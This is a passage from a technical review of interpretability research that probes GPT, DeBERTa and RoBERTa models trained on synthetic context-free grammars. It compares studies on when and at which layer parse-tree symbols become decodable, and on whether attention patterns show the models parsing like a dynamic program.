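| Grammar | Rotary GPT, level 3 | DeBERTa, level 3 | Rotary GPT, level 2 | DeBERTa, level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cfg3b | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.9 |
| cfg3i | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| cfg3h | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| cfg3g | 97.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 | 90.5 |
| cfg3f | 93.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 77.5 |

*Accuracy (%) on ancestor symbols with the full probe*

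DeBERTa scores poorly only on the two hardest grammars. The same argument would predict poor scores on the other three, since their strings are about as long and nearby symbols should be at least as useful for filling gaps. The full probe might be raising the scores on these easier grammars. It may be able to identify the level-2 symbol from a weighted sum over accurate lower-level symbols, even if DeBERTa never computed that symbol.

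There are other possible causes. DeBERTa learned only from the 15% of symbols in each window that it had to predict. If it trained for as many steps as the GPT models, it made about 0.7 billion predictions, compared with their 4.9 billion. In its training strings, a level-2 constituent of 100 symbols would also have had about 12 symbols masked and one or two replaced at random, which makes a hard grammar even harder to parse. Allen-Zhu and Li report divergence only for the GPT models, so it isn't clear how well DeBERTa learned cfg3f.

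*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* measures, in small BERT models trained on cfg3b, how much the prediction for a masked symbol changes when the surrounding symbols are also hidden. A small model that learned from successive snapshots of a larger one showed less change than a model that learned only from the final version, so it made better use of distant context. The probe also predicted nonterminals more accurately from this model. These results fit the idea that models form nonterminals when they need wide context, although better training could have improved context use and probe accuracy independently.

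We could test Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation directly on cfg3f. The inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible prediction for a masked symbol from the whole string, and a similar calculation could give the best prediction from 20 symbols on either side. If the two were almost equally good, the explanation would look right. If the whole string gave clearly better predictions, we would have to ask why DeBERTa hadn't learned to use it.

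### Parse trees from an English-like grammar

Zhao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about masked-token models. They used a grammar learned from the Penn Treebank, with about 1,600 nonterminals, to generate 10 million sentences averaging 25 words. The sentences have roughly the structure of English but no coherent meaning. Zhao and colleagues then trained several versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on this text and tried to recover the parse trees from the hidden states.

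The trees rebuilt from the probe's predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of true constituents that the probe finds. A predicted constituent counts as correct if it covers the same words as a true one, even if its nonterminal label is wrong.

| Model | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 layers, 12 heads | 71.3 | 73.7 |
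| 12 layers, 24 heads | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| 6 layers, 12 heads | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| 3 layers, 12 heads | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| 1 layer, 12 heads | 63.2 | 64.8 |
| 12 layers, 3 heads | 64.7 | 62.6 |

*Average F1 per sentence (%) on text from the grammar, using each model's best layer*

English-like grammars are globally ambiguous, so the ceiling is 81.6%, the score of a parser given the true grammar and running the inside-outside algorithm. A two-layer probe on the main 12-layer model comes within eight points of that.

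How impressive this result is depends on the baseline. The same kind of probe scores 39.1% on the model's input vectors, before any layer has combined information from different words. The trained model covers 81% of the distance from that score to the ceiling. Zhao and colleagues also gave a two-layer probe the input vectors of three neighbouring words, and it scored 62.7%, so much of the tree is evidently recoverable from very local information. The trained model covers only 58% of the distance from this higher baseline to the ceiling.

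As Zhao and colleagues point out, a probe can get a respectable F1 score while missing most of the long constituents, because F1 weights every constituent equally and most are short. In a perfectly balanced binary tree, half of the constituents contain two words.

A two-layer probe fitted only to text from the grammar also reached 67.0% on real newspaper sentences from the treebank. Neither the model nor the probe had been trained on meaningful text, so the probe could hardly have relied on word meanings to find the constituents.

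### Span probabilities

In their other experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared their span probes' predictions with the inside-outside algorithm's values on treebank sentences. As a control, they assigned a random number to every pair of words and trained the same probes to predict that number from the words at the ends of the span.

| Span length (words) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
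| Linear, real values | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Linear, random values | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Two-layer, real values | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Two-layer, random values | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

*Correlation between predictions and targets, final layer of the model with 12 layers and 12 heads*

For short spans, both probes do much better on the real values than on the random ones. For ten-word spans, the two-layer probe's advantage on the real values is only 0.09, and the linear probe does better on the random values. The correlation of 0.77 for ten-word spans, though high, is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes their probabilities.

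The table uses Pearson correlation, which mostly reflects whether the probe identifies the few spans with high probabilities. Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of all the spans, is only 0.71 at two words and 0.43 at ten for the two-layer probe. Zhao and colleagues explain that most long spans have probabilities close to zero, so their exact order is very hard to predict. That is a fair reason to prefer Pearson, but it also means that the probe recovers the likely constituents and not the algorithm's full set of values.

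### How far the two studies disagree

Zhao and colleagues found parse information in masked-token models, while Allen-Zhu and Li found that one such model, DeBERTa, lacked the symbols near the root. These findings conflict much less when we compare constituents of similar length. On cfg3f, constituents average about 7 symbols at level 5, 18 at level 4, 43 at level 3 and 100 at level 2. Zhao and colleagues tested probabilities only for spans of up to ten words, and ten falls between the average lengths at levels 5 and 4. DeBERTa does better than the GPT models at those two levels.

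Their sentences also average only 25 words, so 20 words of context on either side of a gap usually covers most or all of the sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation would predict no particular difficulty there. If anything, the results for longer spans resemble DeBERTa's, since the probes recover less as the constituents grow.

The difference between the grammars also matters, because neighbouring words reveal far more of the structure in an English-like grammar than neighbouring symbols do in cfg3f. Zhao and colleagues probed for where each constituent begins and ends, using 10,000 labelled sentences for the tree probes, while Allen-Zhu and Li probed for the name of the nonterminal. But Allen-Zhu and Li's probe was much more powerful, so a weak probe is unlikely to explain DeBERTa's low scores.

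Neither study establishes how close its masked-token models came to the best possible predictions. Zhao and colleagues report a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 107 for their main model and 50.8 for the exact algorithm. But the algorithm was tested with only one word hidden at a time, which is an easier task, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

String length seems the most likely explanation for the contrast, and the grammar's difficulty is nearly as likely. DeBERTa's good scores on cfg3b, cfg3i and cfg3h suggest that length alone isn't enough to cause the problem. Training the same masked-token model on versions of cfg3f with four, five, six and seven levels could separate the two explanations, because it would change string length but leave the rules just as dense.

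## Where in the network and when in training the symbols appear

Allen-Zhu and Li's main results are for the last layer of a fully trained network. They don't show at which layer or how early in training a symbol first becomes readable. To find out, researchers fit the same kind of probe at every layer and at multiple checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

### Probing every layer and checkpoint

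Researchers load a checkpoint, run a set of strings through it, store the hidden states after every layer, and fit a new probe for each combination of checkpoint, layer and symbol. Parley used a 12-layer model, which gives 13 sets of hidden states per checkpoint, counting the input vectors as layer 0. With four checkpoints and three symbols, that made 156 probes. Each probe is a small convex fit, so fitting all of them takes little compute.

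Layer 0 is a useful baseline because the input vector at each position contains only the current symbol and its position. A probe that reads one vector can't do better at this layer than the best guess from those two facts. Any improvement at later layers must come from information that attention has brought in from other positions.

Accuracy can stand still while a probe's probabilities improve, so Parley also measured the probe's loss. For a symbol Z with v possible values, the normalised loss after layer k at training step t is

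L = −(1 / ln v) · average of ln q(Z | x),

where q(Z | x) is the probability that the probe for that layer and step gives to the correct symbol. A probe that guesses uniformly scores 1 and a perfect probe scores 0.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a symbol encoded in the vector tends to stay there unless a later layer cancels it. The informative result is the first layer at which the probe's score stops rising. Because researchers fit a new probe at each layer, a flat curve after that point doesn't prove that later layers keep the symbol in the same form. Applying the layer-6 probe, unchanged, to the hidden states of layers 7 to 12 would test this.

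The layer at which a symbol is found may also depend on the type of probe. A multi-head probe can combine evidence from several positions before the network has brought it together at any one of them, so it may find a symbol at an earlier layer than a probe that reads a single position.

### Symbols nearest the string come first

Allen-Zhu and Li fitted their multi-head probe to 40 checkpoints of the standard and relative GPT models, one every 2,500 training steps. They don't name the grammar, but the final scores match those for cfg3f.

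| Training steps | Standard, level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Relative, level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| 2,500 | 84.2 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 68.7 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| 10,000 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 97.1 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 83.4 |
| 25,000 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
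| 50,000 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Final model | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |

*Accuracy (%) on ancestor symbols. The untrained network is a relative GPT in both halves of the table.*

After 2,500 steps, the probe on the standard GPT already identifies 99.5% of level-6 symbols and 84.2% of level-5 symbols. At level 4 it identifies 57.2%, which is better than on an untrained network. At levels 3 and 2 it does no better than on an untrained network, so the 68.7% at level 2 does not show progress, even though it is higher than the level-4 figure.

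The levels start from different baselines, so they are easier to compare by when each one reaches half of its eventual gain. In the standard GPT, level 5 reaches that point within 2,500 steps, level 4 by 5,000, level 3 by 22,500 and level 2 by 37,500. The relative GPT follows the same order much faster, with levels 5 and 4 reaching it within 2,500 steps, level 3 by 5,000 and level 2 by 10,000.

The standard GPT was still improving near the root when training ended. Its level-2 score rose by 5.4 points in the second half of training, even though the learning rate was falling steadily, while the relative GPT's rose by only 0.5. Some of the standard model's weakness at level 2 may therefore be due to slow learning rather than a limit on what the architecture can represent, and longer training would settle the question.

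Boundary scores improve in a similar order. After 2,500 steps, the standard GPT's boundary scores at levels 3 and 2 still equal the untrained network's (98.1% and 99.4%), and the level-2 score doesn't change until step 12,500. In the relative GPT, the level-2 boundary score reaches its final value of 99.8% by step 12,500, when the level-2 symbol score is still 86.0%. This suggests that the network locates the largest constituents before it can reliably identify them. However, a difference of 0.1 points in boundary accuracy amounts to a quarter of a mistake per string, so rounding could hide further progress.

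The model learns the levels at overlapping times. Over the same 40,000 steps, the standard GPT's level-4 score rises from 83.4% to 93.3% and its level-3 score rises from 66.1% to 84.4%. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the continuing improvement at the lower levels to "backward feature correction", in which training the deeper layers also corrects what the earlier layers compute. They warn against concluding that the layers could be trained one at a time. Their curves are compatible with this explanation, but they would look much the same if the model simply kept learning each level at its own pace. A direct test would be to freeze the early layers at step 10,000 and see whether the level-4 score stops improving.

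### Evidence from the predictions

A probe can find a symbol that has no effect on the network's output, so evidence about timing that doesn't depend on probes is useful. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found some by removing the upper part of their grammar. Their full grammar makes strings of 16 symbols through four rounds of rules that replace each symbol with a pair. In a filtered version, they draw the symbols k steps below the root independently of one another, given the root, while keeping each symbol's overall probabilities the same as in the full grammar. The ordinary rules apply below that level.

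With k = 2, for example, a string consists of four blocks of four symbols. The rules link the symbols within a block, but the blocks are related only through the root. With k = 4, all 16 symbols are independent given the root. An exact algorithm gives the best prediction of a masked symbol for every version.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a masked-token model on the full grammar and compared its predictions with those of each of these algorithms throughout training. The model's predictions first came closest to those of the algorithms for heavily filtered strings, then matched those of the algorithms for longer and longer blocks. Accuracy on the filtered test sets changed in steps. The network therefore began to use larger constituents later, the same order that probing showed in the cfg3f models.

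### Each drop in loss has its symbol

Parley combined the two approaches by calculating the loss that each new piece of grammatical knowledge should produce, then probing for the symbol that supplies that knowledge. He trained his last-symbol models on strings of every shape that the grammar's three rounds of rules allow, and tested them on the strings in which every rule produces three symbols. About one training string in 8,192 has that shape, so the network must generalise to do well on the test.

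At first the models use only the two symbols before the gap. Suppose these are a and b, and the missing symbol is c. Either one rule produced a b c, or a rule produced b c and the a belongs to the constituent before it. Each possibility allows about vf values for c, where v is the number of symbols per level and f is the density of rules. Together they allow about 2vf, less some overlap, so the loss is approximately

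ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2.

If the network could tell that the last three symbols form one constituent, only the first possibility would remain and the loss would be about ln(vf). (Both formulas are approximations for large vf, and here vf is only 2.)

Telling this requires the symbol just before. If positions 22 to 24 are a complete constituent, three symbols are left, and since no rule produces a single symbol, they must all belong together. Parley therefore expected the level-3 symbol over positions 22–24 to become decodable when the loss fell to the lower value. Further drops should need symbols from further back:

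| Training step | Newly decodable symbol | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | none of the three | – |
| 16,384 | level 3, positions 22–24 | the last three symbols form one constituent |
| 262,144 | level 3, positions 19–21 | with its neighbour, it restricts the last level-3 symbol |
| 2,097,152 | level 2, positions 1–9 | it helps to restrict the last level-2 symbol |

The probe results confirmed this sequence. The earlier checkpoints also serve as a control, because the same linear probe, with the same number of labelled strings, fails on them. If the probe were computing the symbols itself, it should have succeeded there too.

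The last stage takes the longest and brings the smallest gain. By the last checkpoint, the model had trained on 268 million strings. With Parley's settings, his formula for the number of possible last symbols gives about 2 when the network has learned only the lowest layer of rules, 1.4 when it has learned two layers, and 1.3 when it has learned all three. Learning the third layer lowers the loss by only about 0.09 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), compared with 0.34 for the second. Such a weak signal could explain why the symbols nearest the root appear so late.

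Four checkpoints are too few to tell whether a symbol becomes decodable shortly before the loss falls or at the same time. Parley also probed only three of the twelve nonterminals below the root. Denser checkpoints around each drop in the loss would help settle the order, since a symbol that became decodable well after the drop could not have caused it.

### Why the stages are sharper in some grammars

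Parley's loss falls in distinct steps, while the cfg3f scores rise in smooth, overlapping curves. He attributes the steps to his grammar's random rules in separate layers, which make correlations with the last symbol much weaker for each layer further up the tree. His test also measures only one symbol in one tree shape. Allen-Zhu and Li's models predict every symbol of strings with many tree shapes, so gains at different levels probably blend together.

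*Unraveling Syntax* found that small transformers trained on probabilistic grammars reduce loss on all the subgrammars (the smaller grammars contained in the full one) in parallel, unlike children, who master simple structures before complex ones. This can be reconciled with the other two studies because large constituents are made of small ones. When a network learns the rules nearest the string, its predictions improve inside every constituent that uses them, including the largest. Loss on all the subgrammars can therefore fall together while the nonterminals become decodable one level at a time.

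The relative GPT shows this overlap. After 2,500 steps, it scores above the untrained baseline at every level, by 46 points at level 5 and 2 points at level 2. "Nearest the string first" means that the levels nearest the string improve fastest, though the others can start improving before those have finished.

### One layer per level on fixed trees

The clearest pattern across layers comes from grammars whose trees all have the same shape. Garnier-Brun and colleagues used masked-token models with four layers, one for each round of rules, and fitted a two-layer readout to each layer for each level of ancestor. Readouts from layer k accurately predicted ancestors up to k levels above the string but were less accurate for higher ancestors.

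The constituents in this grammar have 2, 4, 8 and 16 symbols, so each layer appears to double the stretch of string that a position summarises. Comparing the layers and training the readouts on only two positions both suggest that this pattern comes from the network rather than the readouts.

The filtered grammars provide a third, more convincing check. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained separate networks on strings with different amounts of filtering, then probed the last layer of each network on strings from the full grammar. With k = 2, the readout recovered only the ancestors one and two steps above the string, and with k = 3, only those one step above it. The test strings had the higher ancestors in every case, and the readouts were trained on the same labels. They failed to recover the higher ancestors because training had never required those networks to gather information from longer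 blocks.

This rules out readouts that parse the string unaided, but a readout could still look up a parent symbol from its two children. In that case, the network could be up to one step behind the readout at every layer. Fitting linear probes to the same hidden states would show whether the network is behind.

A network doesn't need one layer per level of the grammar. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained models to name the root of each string, three layers did about as well as four, and only the one-layer model needed far more data. Training may tend to produce a one-to-one correspondence when the network has as many layers as the grammar has levels. When the filtered grammar needed fewer layers than the network had, most of the extra attention layers seemed to go unused.

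The standard exact method for predicting a masked symbol passes information up the tree and then back down, which takes about eight steps here. Garnier-Brun and colleagues designed a transformer that does both passes at once in four layers by storing extra intermediate results. For their grammar, this design needs only 28 numbers per position, and their trained models had 128.

Next-token models show a related progression. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, trained such models on probabilistic grammars and probed their hidden states for information that classical parsing algorithms use. Early layers collected local patterns, and later layers combined them into a compact summary for predicting the next symbol. According to Parley, these experiments used a fixed tree shape.

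Zhou and colleagues also designed a transformer that parses grammars with two-symbol rules. Its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length. In a balanced tree, doubling the string's length adds one level, so the design uses a constant number of layers per level. They found that the trained models' predictions and internal representations closely resembled those of their design.

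Parley found the same one-to-one match with a different measurement. He trained three-layer models on strings with the all-triple shape, then fitted a linear probe to predict the missing last symbol from the hidden state at position 26, the last position the model reads. After the first layer, the probe was about as good as the best prediction from the lowest rules alone. After the second layer, it matched the best prediction from two layers of rules, and after the third, it matched the best possible prediction.

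### More layers for varying trees

When the trees vary, the network also has to infer where constituents begin and end. Parley found that models trained on strings with varying trees use their layers differently.

He trained one model with six layers and another with twelve. In both, the probe's accuracy on the level-2 symbol at position 9 and on the two level-3 symbols reached its maximum by the middle layer (layer 3 in the smaller model and layer 6 in the larger one) and stayed the same in later layers.

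At position 26, the loss of the probe for the missing symbol continued to fall through the second half of the network, showing that the remaining layers improved the prediction. Fitting this probe at an intermediate layer is equivalent to removing the later layers and training a new output layer, so it directly measures what the later layers contribute. The fully trained model needed more layers to reach its best prediction than it did at step 262,144, when it had not yet learned the level-2 symbol. Early in training, when the models used only the last few symbols, the loss stopped falling after the first few layers.

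Parley repeated the test on strings of other shapes, grouped by length, and found roughly the same curve, though the final loss varied somewhat for the shortest strings. The division into two halves therefore also appears in strings other than the rare all-triple ones.

On varying trees, Parley's three-layer model never reached the best possible loss, even after he widened it to about as many parameters as the six-layer model, trained it for about 10 million steps and tried several optimiser settings. He conjectures that the minimum is four layers, one more than the number of rounds of rules. These failed attempts don't prove it, because another training method might succeed with three. Six layers trained better and more stably, and twelve made almost no further difference.

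The comparison between fixed and varying trees is confounded by depth, because the fixed-tree model had three layers and the varying-tree models had six or twelve. A six-layer model trained on fixed trees might also represent the symbols by its middle layers and use the remaining layers for prediction. The three-layer models trained on varying trees failed while the one trained on fixed trees succeeded, which is better evidence that varying trees need more layers.

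### The last layer and the middle layer

Allen-Zhu and Li read the symbols from the last layer, while Parley found them complete by the middle layer. These results are compatible, because a symbol present in the last layer may have appeared several layers earlier. In Parley's models, a probe recovers the symbols as accurately from the last layer as from the middle one.

Allen-Zhu and Li did fit their probe to all 12 layers of the standard and relative GPT models. They report that ancestor symbols and boundaries near the root become readable only in the deeper layers. This agrees with the order in the other studies, but the experiments differ in several ways that could shift the exact layer:

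| Study | Rounds of rules | Trees | Training task | Layers | Probe reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 6 | varying | every next symbol | 12 | the whole string |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | 4 | fixed | one masked symbol | 4 | one position |
| Parley, fixed trees | 3 | fixed | last symbol | 3 | one position |
| Parley, varying trees | 3 | varying | last symbol | 6 or 12 | one position |

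The level-2 symbol was complete by layer 3 of Parley's six-layer model and by about layer 6 of his twelve-layer model. The twelve-layer model was also half as wide, with vectors of 256 numbers instead of 512, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the fraction of the network, about half in both models, is probably a better guide than the layer number. If the same fraction applied to cfg3f, the level-2 symbols would be complete by about layer 6. But cfg3f has twice as many rounds of rules, so its models may need a larger fraction of their layers to form those symbols.

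The training task probably matters as much as the tree shape. Parley's models make no prediction at position 9, so training does not push the later layers to replace the level-2 symbol there. In a next-token model, the later layers must also prepare a prediction at that position, and they could overwrite parts of the symbol that no other position still needs. Allen-Zhu and Li's results show that most of the information about the symbol survives at the ends of constituents in their models.

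The pattern also depends on which hidden states the output layer receives. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' root-naming task, it received those from all 16 positions, so no single position had to contain the whole answer. Those models' attention patterns still reflected the tree, but the layers' roles were much less distinct than in the masked-token models.

Probing only the last layer of a masked-token model could miss symbols that earlier layers encode. DeBERTa's low scores near the root on cfg3f came from its last layer, and Allen-Zhu and Li's layer-by-layer results cover only GPT models. DeBERTa's middle layers might encode a level-2 symbol that is lost in the last layers, where the computation focuses on predicting the masked tokens. RoBERTa's higher parsing scores on English-like text came from each model's best layer, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Running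 the existing probe on all 12 layers of DeBERTa would show whether the level-2 symbols are missing throughout the network or only at the end.

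## What accurate probes show about parsing

An accurate probe shows that a network's hidden states contain the grammar's symbols. It does not show that the network parses, because parsing is a procedure and a probe detects only its possible results. Allen-Zhu and Li try to find evidence of the procedure itself by combining the probe results with measurements of attention.

### The dynamic-programming argument

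Dynamic programming needs a place to store partial results and a rule for combining them. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that trained models have both.

The probe's labels are enough to reconstruct every entry in the dynamic-programming parsing table that lies on the correct parse tree. Suppose a level has boundaries at positions 3 and 5 but not at 4, and the ancestor symbol at position 5 is B. Then B produces positions 4 to 5. Since the probes recover both boundaries and symbols, the hidden states contain enough information to reconstruct all of these entries, which form the table's "backbone".

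The string yyxyx also illustrates the combining rule. Its S joins an A that ends at position 3 to a B that ends at position 5, and the local probes find each symbol near the end of its constituent. To form the S, the network must therefore move information from position 3 to position 5. In general, it must move information from the end of one constituent to the end of the next. This is true for every order of filling the table, so Allen-Zhu and Li looked for these transfers in the attention weights.

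Generating strings takes a second table, which lists the symbols that can follow each prefix. A B can follow yyx because S → A B and the A is complete. After yyxy, the next symbol must be x because the B after position 3 begins with y. To work this out at position 4, the network has to read position 3, where the A, a larger constituent, ends. A network that computes this table should therefore attend between neighbouring constituent ends at different levels. Calculating the probabilities of the next symbols requires the same reads.

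A table entry consists of a symbol, a start and an end. The argument for storage is incomplete because Allen-Zhu and Li did not test whether the hidden state at a constituent's end also encodes its start. In the example, the researcher takes the start of the B from the boundary at position 3, and so assembles the entry from two places. A probe that predicts the length of the constituent that has just ended would directly test whether the hidden state there encodes the start.

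### Attention between constituent ends

Attention in these models depends mainly on distance. Some heads concentrate on nearby positions and others on distant ones, even in the standard GPT, which receives only absolute positions. A head that favours nearby positions will also favour nearby constituent ends, whether or not it detects them. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore subtracted the average effect of distance:

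r(j→i) = a(j→i) − ā(j−i).

Here a(j→i) is the weight that position j gives to position i in one head on one string, and ā(p) is the same head's average weight over all strings and all pairs p positions apart. If a head gives an average weight of 0.10 to the position seven places back, but gives 0.25 to a constituent end at that distance, the remainder is 0.15.

The remainders are larger when position i is a constituent end, and drop quickly one or two positions to either side. They are larger still when both positions are ends at the same level. Between two ends, they shrink as the number of constituents separating them grows. This also holds for ends at different levels, as the second table requires. Different layers specialise in different levels.

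The subtraction removes the effect of distance but not the effect of which terminals are involved. In cfg3f, only one of the ten right-hand sides at level 6 ends in a 3, so a head that gave less weight to 3s would appear to favour constituent ends. The comparison of near and far neighbours is less vulnerable to this problem because it is between ends and other ends. Averaging over pairs with the same distance and the same two terminals would control for both distance and terminal identity.

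The two weak models in the same study pose a bigger problem. In the uniform and position-only versions of GPT, attention is the same for every string, so the remainder is essentially zero by design. Attention in these models cannot target constituent ends, yet probes recover the symbols from them about as well as from the relative GPT. The weak models' predictions are somewhat less accurate, and Allen-Zhu and Li reasonably conclude that attention based only on position isn't enough to learn the grammars fully. But the probe results mean that attention to constituent ends is at most one way of forming the symbols. In the weak models, fixed attention must bring in a mixture of earlier positions, and the feed-forward networks must extract the relevant information from it.

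### What good prediction requires

A model that predicts well has to contain some information about the parse, whatever its method. In the toy grammar, the string ends after two constituents if the first was an A, and continues if it was a B. An end marker must therefore follow xyyx (A B), while x and y are equally likely to follow yxyx (B B).

The output layer computes a score for each possible next symbol as a weighted sum of the final hidden state (after a normalisation step in GPT-2). The score for the end marker minus the score for x is therefore also a weighted sum. In any network that predicts well, including one that has memorised all 12 strings, this difference must be high after xyyx and low after yxyx, so it is already an accurate linear probe for the first constituent.

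The requirement applies only to the position making the prediction. After two symbols, xy and yx, both strings continue with a B, so the correct predictions are identical. After three symbols, xyy and yxy, the next symbol is x in both cases. The final hidden states at positions 2 and 3 could therefore be the same for both strings. At position 4, where the difference matters, the transformer can attend to the first two symbols and identify the constituent then, so it doesn't need to store an A where the A ends. A recurrent network reads each symbol only once, so it would have to carry the information forward.

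At position 4, the network only has to track what is still to come, not the symbol of the constituent it has already read. It could simply record whether zero or one constituent remains. A probe for the first constituent's symbol would score perfectly on that record, because each possible symbol corresponds to a different number of remaining constituents.

Probing for distinctions that don't affect the prediction is therefore more informative. For example, two of the four root rules in cfg3f are root → 20 20 and root → 20 21, and in both cases the string ends after the second constituent. If no linear function of the hidden states could separate a final 20 from a final 21 in these strings, a probe would have to guess at about a fifth of all positions. Half the guesses would be wrong, so level-2 accuracy could not exceed about 90%. Probe accuracy is 93.5% for the relative model and 94.2% for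 the rotary model.

These models therefore seem to make more of the parse available than they need for the prediction at the end of the string. The multi-head probe might still be computing the level-2 symbol from level-3 symbols, many of which the model needs. A cleaner test would apply the diagonal probe only to the last position of these strings, excluding cases where the prefix doesn't determine whether the string has ended. If the probe succeeded there, it would be hard to argue that the model encodes the level-2 symbol only because prediction requires it.

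### Spans outside the parse

The usual labels cover only the correct tree, but a parser that fills the whole table also creates entries the tree doesn't use. In yyxyx, the unused entries are the B at positions 2–3 and the A at positions 3–4.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal | y | y | x | y | x |
| Level-2 constituent that ends here | – | – | A | – | B |
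| Level-2 symbols that fit some span ending here | – | – | A, B | A | B |

The bottom row could serve as the labels for a new probe. The label for a position and nonterminal would be "yes" if the nonterminal can produce some span ending at that position. The inside algorithm supplies these labels, since a nonterminal's inside value for a span is above zero exactly when it can produce that span. Researchers would fit a linear probe to single hidden states and score it for each nonterminal only on positions where no constituent with that nonterminal actually ends, such as position 3 for B.

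In the closest published experiment, Zhao and colleagues probed for span probabilities. Those probabilities are zero both for the "yx" at positions 2–3 and for a span that fits no rule, so a probe for them could not detect the extra entries.

The new probe's task would be too easy in the toy grammar, because two or three terminals determine every label. In cfg3 the probe should target level 5 or higher, where recognising that a span fits a rule requires combining smaller constituents. The untrained network and the raw symbols would again serve as baselines. The negative examples should be spans that resemble valid constituents but fit no rule. Otherwise the probe could score well just by detecting common endings.

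It would also help to distinguish between unused spans that are impossible from the start and those that remain possible for a while. For example, once a model has read "yy", the first constituent must be an A, so no B can begin at position 2. In cfg3f, however, a 9 over the symbols 3 3 can remain possible until they turn out to begin an 8.

Clearly beating the baselines on the impossible spans would be strong evidence of bottom-up table filling, because those entries are useless for prediction. Success on only the temporarily possible spans would suggest a left-to-right method that keeps several candidate parses. This would be weaker evidence of parsing, because the next-symbol probabilities depend on those candidates. If the probe failed on both, the network might keep only one parse, combine the candidates without storing them separately, or store them in a form a linear probe can't read.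 It might also erase rejected candidates in later layers, so the test should cover every layer.

Failure would not refute Allen-Zhu and Li, who hold that only the backbone entries are necessary, but it would make their account harder to distinguish from competing ones.

### Many algorithms, one set of entries

Allen-Zhu and Li say that identifying the exact algorithm a transformer uses is nearly impossible. For a string of n symbols, they estimate that the table's calculations can be ordered in at least n! raised to a power that grows with n² ways. Splitting three-symbol rules into pairs adds exponentially many variants. They therefore looked for two features common to all these algorithms, the backbone entries and the reads between neighbouring ends.

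The decodable symbols and attention links would look the same for a parser that uses a table and a simple stack parser. The stack parser reads yyx and replaces it with A, reads yx and replaces it with B, then replaces A B with S. It produces the same three symbols at the same positions as the table method and joins neighbours in the same way, but it has no table and never records the unused B at positions 2–3.

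Table-filling methods can differ greatly in how much work they do in parallel. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers can parse in a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the string's length, if they can repeat layers and use extra blank positions as workspace. The paper describes Allen-Zhu and Li's probes as showing that transformers "simulate a dynamic program", a stronger claim than Allen-Zhu and Li's own description of a "DP-like" approach. Its later wording, that interpretability results "hint at" the syntactic information used in parsing, is closer to what the evidence supports.

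### A transformer built by hand

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues proved in June 2026 that a transformer can parse layered grammars while keeping the nonterminals linearly separable (*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*). Their design handles each possible tree shape separately. In every layer, one attention head per shape gathers the children of a constituent from fixed positions. The feed-forward network works as a lookup table that matches the children to a rule and writes the parent symbol into a separate part of the vector, so the lower symbols remain available. Once the network has parsed the prefix, more feed-forward layers work down from the root to find the symbols that can come next.

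For a grammar with d rounds of rules, the design uses d transformer layers and 5d + 7 feed-forward layers. It can make the total probability it gives to impossible next symbols as small as desired, but the theorem doesn't require it to match the true probabilities of the possible ones.

This result shows that accurate prediction, bottom-up parsing and successful linear probes can all occur in one network. Nandakumar and colleagues, who call it an existence proof, set the network's weights by hand, so it provides little evidence about trained networks.

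The design's size is another reason to doubt that training finds it. It needs one attention head per layer for every tree shape. If pairs and triples can mix freely through six rounds of rules, the same number as in cfg3, there are about 2 × 10^88 shapes, whereas GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. The theorem also requires all the rules for a symbol to have the same length, which excludes both cfg3f and the toy grammar. The uniform and position-only GPTs also use fixed attention, but they have far too few heads to handle each tree shape separately.

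### Different patterns with the same accuracy

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence, from a simpler language, that training can reach different solutions. The language consists of strings of balanced brackets, such as [()], with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, and earlier work had found attention heads that appeared to do this by focusing on the last unmatched bracket.

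Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted the final closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not have stack-like attention. They also trained models from 40 random starting points and compared their attention patterns on the same string by summing the squared differences between attention weights. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns.

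A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what can follow, so the contributions of the two brackets must cancel in a good predictor. Wen and colleagues prove that, for a restricted class of two-layer models, this balance is necessary for optimal prediction at every length, and that it is also sufficient with suitable further layers. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives equal weight to every earlier position. Models they trained with this uniform attention were over 99% accurate.

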